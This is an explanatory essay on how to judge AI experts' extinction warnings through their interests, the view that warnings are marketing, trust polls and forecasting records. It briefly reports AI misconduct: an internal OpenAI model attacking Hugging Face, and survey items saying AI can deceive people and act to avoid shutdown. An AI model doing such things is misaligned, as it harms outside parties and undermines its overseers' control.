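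Lab leaders also have a stake in regulation. Some developers release open models, publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that a developer who does this can no longer monitor the model or withdraw access to it. Anthropic sells access to its models without publishing their weights, so restrictions on open models could remove some of its competitors. Anthropic has replied that it never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

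Safety researchers at AI companies depend on them for a salary and often hold shares. Those outside often depend on philanthropists who already consider AI dangerous, as Grace's critics pointed out about AI Impacts. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun has called effective altruism, the movement behind much of this money, "super toxic". The usual reply is that researchers were worried before they chose this work, which is probably true of most of them and answers the charge of dishonesty. But donors can still fill a field with one opinion by funding people who already hold it, just as tobacco companies could choose their scientists.

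An employee's interests also conflict with one another. Hubinger's job would matter less if AI turned out to be harmless, but saying that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence is unlikely to please its customers. People therefore can't tell from his pay whether his estimate of 10% is too high or too low.

Sceptics also have interests, but these attract less attention. LeCun led AI research at Meta, which published the weights of its models, and now chairs a start-up called AMI Labs. In June, while raising $1 billion for AMI Labs, he warned that the large AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Marcus publishes a newsletter with subscribers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a book called *AI Snake Oil*. Each has a reputation for doubt that would suffer if he changed his mind. When questioned about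 his motives, LeCun says he is defending open models, which anyone can use, against a few companies that want control. His opinions came before his start-up, but they fit the interests of Meta, his previous employer.

Academics who advise governments may have business interests that readers can't see. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a 2024 paper on evidence-based AI policy by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose company affiliations held by five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies that future rules might affect.

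Knowing a speaker's interests is most useful for judging narrow claims, where it is clear which answer benefits the speaker. A lab leader gains if people believe his company's safeguards work. A grant-funded researcher gains if people believe the field needs more grants, and LeCun gains if investors believe his competitors are overvalued. A listener can reasonably want independent evidence for each of these claims. Interests are less useful for judging estimates of the probability of extinction, because members of every group could profit from a high estimate or a low one.

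### Warnings as marketing

Many sceptics argue that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of human extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says such stories also attract press coverage.

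LeCun accused Amodei of trying to limit competition. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had spent years "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading the fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

LeCun traced Amodei's behaviour to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained when Amodei was its vice president of research. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released only a smaller version in February 2019 because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. The next day, *New Scientist* called the fears exaggerated. Cornell researchers later found that the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a half-size version that OpenAI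 had released in August 2019.

Both versions scored about the same, which is fair evidence that OpenAI gained little safety by holding back the largest one. The similar scores don't show that convincing fake text was harmless. They also don't show OpenAI's motive, because a sincerely cautious company would have held the model back too. The warning was also about fake news rather than extinction.

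Some evidence counts against the idea that companies invented the danger. In 1965, 50 years before OpenAI was founded, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The remark that Blumenthal read out to Altman is weaker evidence because Altman wrote it in February 2015, less than a year before OpenAI's launch, when he may already have been thinking about a company.

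People with nothing to sell have repeated the warnings. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* notes that hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many academics signed it alongside Altman and Amodei. Coxon kept warning about extinction after he quit his job at Anthropic.

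Most of the largest technology companies also play down the danger. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected their leaders' statements about two years after the release of ChatGPT. Musk was the only current head of one of these companies who had explicitly said that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, would have had more reason than almost anyone to spread fear if fear helped sell AI, but he compared the technology to a microwave oven.

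Mark Zuckerberg apparently thought that fear of AI was bad for business. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, cited in *Obsolete*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

A story about AI's unlimited power was more useful to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Nvidia and Microsoft, which already had profitable products. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to spend enormous sums on something that did not exist yet. But Altman and Amodei became more cheerful in public as their companies grew. In 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in 2024 Amodei published a long essay about how wonderful AI could make the world. If the cheerful statements count as marketing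 too, the theory that the warnings are marketing no longer predicts what an executive will say.

The critics make two different claims. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That is close to saying that the industry invented it, which is implausible because too many people would have had to keep the secret. Meta and Nvidia would also have profited from exposing it. LeCun has known many of the people involved for years, yet in November he offered an interpretation of Amodei's career rather than a private admission. In October he had told *Fortune* that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says and so fits badly with the idea of a calculated campaign.

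Obsolete reports that an employee of one of the leading companies, when asked what its founders really thought, said that the concern was usually genuine. The employee had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant". Employees have interests too, and the public hears this account only through a reporter, but it is firsthand evidence that could have supported the accusation of insincerity and did not.

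The more modest claim is that some executives profit from a warning they may well believe. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch, and Korosec said much the same on TechCrunch. This requires no conspiracy, and it is probably true of some companies at some times. O'Kane, however, thought the recent incidents looked bad for the companies. An internal OpenAI model had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which suggested to him that OpenAI did not fully control it.

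A listener who accepts the modest claim should give an executive's warning little weight, but should not treat the profit motive as evidence that AI is safe. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from warning people about burglars, and burglary is still a real risk.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

The modest claim is also a reason to look for people whose warnings go against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. People rarely give up a good job for something they don't believe, so his departure is strong evidence that he believes his warnings, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

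An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a researcher who believes AI is very dangerous has a 10% chance of resigning to say so, and one who doesn't believe it has a 1% chance. Suppose also that 60% of researchers would believe in the danger if it were real, and 40% if it weren't. A listener starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and therefore a 50% chance that any given researcher believes in it.

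After a resignation, the chance that the researcher is sincere rises to 91%. The chance of resigning is:

- if the danger is real, 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.064
- if it isn't, 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.046

The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the chance that the danger is real rises only from 50% to 58%. Even a sacrifice great enough to make the listener certain that the researcher was sincere would raise it only to 60%, because sincere researchers are often wrong in this example. To learn more, the listener needs to know how good researchers are at judging the danger, and a resignation doesn't reveal that.

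People who leave their jobs can also give up less than it seems. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and had other reasons to retire. Coxon was giving up more of his career, and another of the TechCrunch journalists, Anthony Ha, distinguished him from executives for that reason. But Coxon also became famous, and Marcus (2026) calls him "the media darling of the moment" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Some people who left OpenAI faced a more measurable loss, because their exit agreements put their shares at risk if they criticised the company.

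News coverage also tends to feature researchers who resign with a warning, and to leave out colleagues who think the danger is exaggerated and stay in their jobs. A viewer who sees three resignations on television therefore learns little about what the other employees believe.

Sceptics can also have something to lose from their opinions. LeCun told *Fortune* that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He has also staked his reputation on a start-up that will probably struggle if today's leading companies are right about how to build advanced AI. This is a good reason to believe he means what he says about their technology, although he has less at stake on the question of extinction.

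Someone who resigns can still be an excellent source on what he saw himself. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast that humanity may not survive the next five years, but defends him against people who have lied about his career. Marcus points out that Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and can presumably report what many people there think. Coxon's firsthand knowledge counts for a great deal on that subject, and his willingness to give up his job makes it more likely that he is reporting honestly.

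## Surveys of whom the public trusts on AI

Pollsters have asked thousands of people whom they trust on AI. Most respondents had little to go on except the news and a general sense of how companies and scientists behave, so their answers show whom the public trusts when it relies on ubiquitous discrimination. The polls don't measure how accurate these judgments are, even when most respondents agree. Measuring that would require comparing the ratings with how reliable each expert later turned out to be.

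### Competent but less trustworthy

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Members of a national panel rated 13 items covering credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, self-correction and benefit to society. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. These are some of the averages from February 2025, when 1,716 people took part.

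| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Benefit to the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Not cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Preventing fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

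The public marks AI scientists down more than twice as much for trustworthiness as for competence. People evidently judge the two separately, as a careful judge of experts should. They also see AI scientists as only slightly more likely than other scientists to cut corners or get away with fraud. Their distrust seems to be more about AI scientists' motives and the possible consequences of their work than about whether they do the work properly.

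That is a reasonable suspicion for people who can't assess the research but have some idea who pays for it. They could also have picked the suspicion up from the news, which has covered AI more and more negatively. Walter and colleagues say further studies are needed to establish whether the coverage causes the distrust.

The category "AI scientists" is also very broad. It could mean Hinton, LeCun or an engineer at OpenAI, and these people say very different things about extinction. A respondent who gives AI scientists a 2 for trustworthiness might doubt their warnings or their reassurances, and the score doesn't show which.

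Political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists in 2023. Liberals rated all three groups higher than conservatives did, by 0.28 points for AI scientists and 1.32 for climate scientists. In Kahan's experiment on climate authors, whom people accepted as an expert depended largely on their values. In early 2025, this was mostly not yet true of Americans judging AI scientists. Ideology and choice of news outlets together explained only 7% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, so it isn't clear what people based their judgements on.

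Opinions of AI companies have since become more partisan. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) tracked net trust in ten leading AI brands, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Republicans trust the companies more, although conservatives had rated AI scientists slightly lower. A voter who follows their party could hold opposite opinions of a company and the scientists it employs.

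### What people know and whom they trust

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a campaigning nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, so it has a position on the survey's questions. Respondents often chose university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists as the sources they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, but one in five trusted nobody.

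The pollsters also gave each respondent a score out of 16 for knowing what AI could already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits. People with high scores favoured university researchers, and those with moderate scores favoured international bodies as well. When asked who should decide how to develop advanced AI, the low scorers put technology companies first, while respondents as a whole put them fourth.

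The knowledge score partly measures worry, so this result may not show that people stop relying on companies once they learn more about AI. Two of the facts tested were that AI can deceive people and that it can act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who already feared AI would be more likely to get these right. High scorers were also more likely to have been to college. The low group contained only about 300 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so "as much as" is approximate.

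Frequent AI users, technology workers and self-described AI experts were more like the low scorers than the high scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to involving the companies. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers.

Technology workers were the respondents most likely to have met the people they were judging. They may have seen that company staff are careful, in which case firsthand knowledge helped them judge whom to trust. They may also like the industry because it pays them. The survey results can't separate these explanations, and none of the questions were about a particular company the respondent knew.

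People who knew more weren't more trusting overall, either. Of the high scorers, 26% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, slightly more than in the whole sample. Among people who had never used AI, 35% trusted nobody.

### Scientists and chief executives

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported a Morning Consult poll from May in which 54% of adults trusted independent scientists to make decisions about AI, while only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies. The two figures are not comparable, because the 54% includes people who trust scientists "a lot" or "some", while the 13% includes only those who trust chief executives "a lot". Another 34% trusted the executives "not at all", so the share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" could be anywhere from 13% to 66%.

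The gap is probably real, though smaller than the announcement suggests. *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a general AP-NORC poll about facts rather than AI, found that 49% of adults were very or extremely likely to believe information that scientists had verified, compared with 13% for information that a business had verified. People seem to apply a general preference for scientists over businesses to AI. That preference is little help when scientists disagree, as they do about the risk of extinction from AI.

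People who use AI several times a day, who are 18% of adults, trust AI company chief executives more than the public as a whole does. When asked whose judgement they would rather rely on for AI regulation, 44% of these frequent users chose an AI company's chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. In the whole sample, 26% chose the executive, 34% chose their member of Congress and 40% weren't sure. A good chatbot is evidence that a company can build chatbots, but much weaker evidence that the company's chief executive would give honest advice about a law that affects him.

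Several large AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, sponsored the gala where the Washington AI Network presented these results. The network had no obvious reason to make chief executives look bad, so the low figure for them is more believable. Anthropic published a similarly unflattering number from its own survey, in which only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

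People who don't say they trust the leaders of AI companies do not necessarily distrust them. In Laughlin's survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement, and many of them may have had no opinion.

A third of the respondents also agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Sceptics such as LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, but Laughlin's list of criticisms didn't include that one, so the survey can't show how many people think the warnings are marketing.

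People can also believe that AI companies have both good and bad motives. In a CBS News poll (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 71% said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have believed both.

Differences between countries are a reason to doubt that trust ratings closely follow a company's reliability. Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing. Net trust was 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India, 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada. ChatGPT may be more useful in some countries than in others, but OpenAI makes it for all of them, and Nigerians and Canadians can't both be right about how far to trust the company. Most of the difference probably comes from the people judging it.

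### Executives many people don't know

Some polls ask about executives by name. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35%, followed by Altman with 31% and Musk with 30%. Amodei got 24%, below Zuckerberg and ahead of only the two leaders of the data company Palantir.

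Many people have never heard of Dario Amodei, which may help explain why the executive best known for emphasising safety does surprisingly badly. The polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 adults of all ages about technology executives in April 2026, and published the answers under titles such as *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes everyone who was unfamiliar with the executive or had a neutral opinion.

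| Executive | Not familiar | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% | 42% |
| Altman | 31% | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| Huang | 45% | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| Amodei | 50% | 12% | 13% | 48% |

Among people with an opinion, Amodei does better than Altman, though he did worse in the CNBC poll. The two polls asked different questions of different age groups, so this doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused Amodei's low CNBC score. But the CNBC percentages seem to include no "don't know" answers, since at least 65% distrusted each leader and 35% trusted the most popular one. Young adults who had never heard of Amodei therefore probably said they didn't trust him.

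Young adults also trust companies less than adults overall do. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 20% of people under 30 have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 27% of all adults. A year earlier, the figure for people under 30 was 30%.

How a pollster treats people with no opinion can therefore change who looks more trustworthy. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, offered a "don't know" option in January, and 44% of respondents chose it for Altman, who had by then been one of the most prominent people in AI for three years.

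CNBC and Verasight asked only about executives, so their figures don't measure how the public rates Hubinger, Christiano, Marcus or LeCun. The closest question in the Bryson Gillette survey was about AI researchers at nonprofits, a category that includes many safety researchers but also people who study bias or privacy. If half the country doesn't know who runs Anthropic, few people are likely to have an informed opinion of the man who leads its alignment research.

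### An hour with one speaker

Poll respondents give their first impressions, often of people they have barely heard of. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard had about an hour to judge one expert, Nate Soares. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions.

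*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports an audience's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

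The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the talk seems to have changed newcomers' estimates most. This could be because the arguments were good and new to them, or because the arguments were bad and only better-informed listeners recognized their flaws. The fall among self-described experts can't show which explanation is right, because it came from only two people.

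The researchers also measured familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

It is unclear how much of the change came from Soares, because there was no control group, such as a second audience that heard a sceptic for an hour or simply answered the questions twice. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number because the speaker wanted one, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll.

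Newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for everyone. They couldn't check any of Soares's predictions during the evening, and in Sah's experiments, confident advisers kept their influence when people couldn't see the advisers' records. An hour with a fluent speaker may have a similar effect. The added confidence would be justified only if newcomers had become better at estimating the risk, which the survey couldn't test.

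### The warning and the person who gives it

Soares's listeners heard his arguments and formed an impression of him at the same time, so the study can't show which of the two persuaded them. In its *Focus Poll* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked people how they felt about Musk's warning that AI is an existential danger. Many found the warning persuasive, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk.

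However, everyone in the poll knew the warning came from Musk. His name may have put some people off, and his fame may have made others take the warning more seriously. The two effects could have cancelled out.

An experimenter could measure the effect by giving everyone the same warning and choosing at random whether to attribute it to a chief executive, a safety researcher or nobody. The same method could test a sceptic's reassurance. Verasight's figures suggest that using real names would be difficult, because almost everyone recognises Musk's name but half the country doesn't recognise Amodei's, and very few people would probably recognise Hubinger's. The experimenter would have to add a job description, such as "a researcher at an AI company who thinks his employer has no plan", and people would then react mostly to the description.

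## What forecasting records show about the three groups

Dated forecasts can show what polls can't, which is whether the experts people trust turn out to be right.

### Famous experts on politics

In the best-known study of this kind, which ran from the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. He had collected more than 80,000 forecasts by the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As a group, the experts did barely better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

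The experts' credentials and politics made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock named two styles after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's "hedgehogs" and "foxes". Hedgehogs explained almost everything with one big theory and were very sure of it. Foxes drew on several theories, hedged their statements and changed their minds more easily, and they forecast better than hedgehogs. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones. Tetlock's explanation was that journalists like guests who tell a simple, dramatic story, as hedgehogs readily do.

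A viewer who trusted experts for their fame and confidence would therefore have done slightly worse than one who picked experts at random. But these were average differences among people who forecast wars and elections, and AI forecasters need to be tested separately.

### A tournament that began before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. The forecasting ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

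By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI achieved. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters', which is the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

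| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the people with the best forecasting records underestimated it more. The four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) if they were independent, but all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so multiplying the ratios counts much of the same evidence four times.

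The AI experts may not have understood AI better than the superforecasters did. Climate experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI and climate experts were different people, but perhaps experts generally expect their own technology to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

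Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

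The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to find out whose views on extinction deserved the most weight, but accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of any long-term risk it examined. A senator who consulted only the most accurate quarter of participants would have heard much the same range of opinion about extinction as one who consulted only the least accurate quarter.

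A modest relationship could still exist, since 38 questions are a small sample and only some concerned AI. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The forecasters in a later survey had seen ChatGPT, and most thought AI was advancing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed what 421 people expected to happen by the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction above 10%. These views were close to those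 of many safety researchers, though most of the forecasters had little experience in AI.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench; skilled humans score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
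| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Their forecasts were accurate on most of the benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), partly because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best software score to 72% before some of them answered. Their forecasts were less accurate on effects outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue the companies earned, and more than three times as much public concern as there turned out to be.

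Respondents to the survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the distance between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect. The median forecasts scored an average of 0.26 on these three questions, slightly worse than always guessing 50%, which scores 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's ability, but this result is a good reason not to assume that people who predict benchmark scores well can also predict danger.

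People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later, who did slightly better by a margin that could easily be chance. Listeners couldn't use a one-year record to decide which side to believe about the next twenty years.

### One rule for forecasts by the lab leaders

Neither the tournament nor the survey graded Amodei, LeCun or the other people the public hears about. Anyone who grades them needs to apply one rule to all of them, or it becomes too easy to excuse a favourite. A forecast counts here only if it describes a result that other people can check. Its words mean what an ordinary listener would have taken them to mean at the time. A forecast is false if the result arrives late, though the length of the delay also matters. A forecast stays open if its date falls after 5 December 2026.

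In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that "in 3 to 6 months" AI would be writing 90% of the code. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI forecasts every year, marks this false. Commenters on jessicata's post disagree about whether he meant lines of code, economically useful code or code at companies like his own, but one links to an evaluation which found that AI had not reached 90% by September 2025 even at Anthropic.

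A year later, in September 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The figure comes from the documents for Anthropic's sale of shares. The company wants to impress investors, but it can face lawsuits if it misleads them in such a document, so the figure is more credible than a remark on stage.

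Amodei's forecast was therefore false, though at his own company it was at most a year too early. The filing does not show that AI writes 90% of the code elsewhere. AI's share of code can also rise without programmers writing less. Anthropic's engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If AI wrote 90% of that, the remaining tenth would still be about 4.5 times the 2024 amount, so they could in principle have been writing more by hand than before.

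A listener who dismissed Amodei's forecast as advertising would have been right about September 2025 but badly prepared for September 2026, and would have done better to add a year to the forecast.

Elon Musk's record is worse. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, which jessicata grades as mostly false. In 2025 he said that superintelligence would arrive "for sure" by the end of 2026, which is now a few weeks away. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that Musk keeps postponing the date and that journalists rarely mention it. Marcus says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no answer.

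Executives who sell AI to businesses also made predictions that were too early. At the start of 2025, Marc Benioff of Salesforce said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would soon bring about a "digital labor revolution". In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes one of that year's agents spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Newport is a sceptic and picked a funny example, but he also acknowledges that agents worked for programming. Anthropic's figures later showed how much they could do in that field.

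### Two forecasts from people worried about safety

The forecast that safety researchers discussed most in 2025 was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. The story has two endings, one catastrophic and one more hopeful.

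The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its authors thought most likely. Their medians were somewhat later, but many readers took the title as the date the authors expected. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median, just as the most common age at which people have a first child can be lower than the age by which half of parents have had one. When Kokotajlo explained this, an OpenAI employee replied "bro what", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). The authors can fairly point to their medians, but under the rule about ordinary listeners, people who remembered only the title had a good excuse for misunderstanding the forecast.

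The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and concluded that progress on things it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. It had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion by June, which took until October. Its revenue forecast for the leading company was slightly low, at $18 billion a year, when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It had also put that company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later judged the lead to be two months at most.

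Their expected dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change came on 10 November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. METR thought AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

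The new evidence also showed that their previous model was wrong. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. They had predicted too much progress for 2025 and too little for 2026. Like Tetlock's foxes, they change their minds in response to evidence and explain why. But listeners should treat their current dates as rough, since new information has shifted those dates by years within months.

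*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, made a similar prediction earlier. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, and he later started an investment fund named after the essay. He predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. Most people would probably now agree that this has happened, though the wording is loose. He also thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that prediction is still unresolved.

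Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting open models to fade as American companies guarded their best methods. In 2026, Chinese developers were releasing open models only months behind the leading ones. He gave no firm date for the prediction, so it doesn't count under the rule, but it was important to his argument because he wanted the government to protect the companies' secrets as a lasting national advantage.

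### What the sceptics got right and wrong

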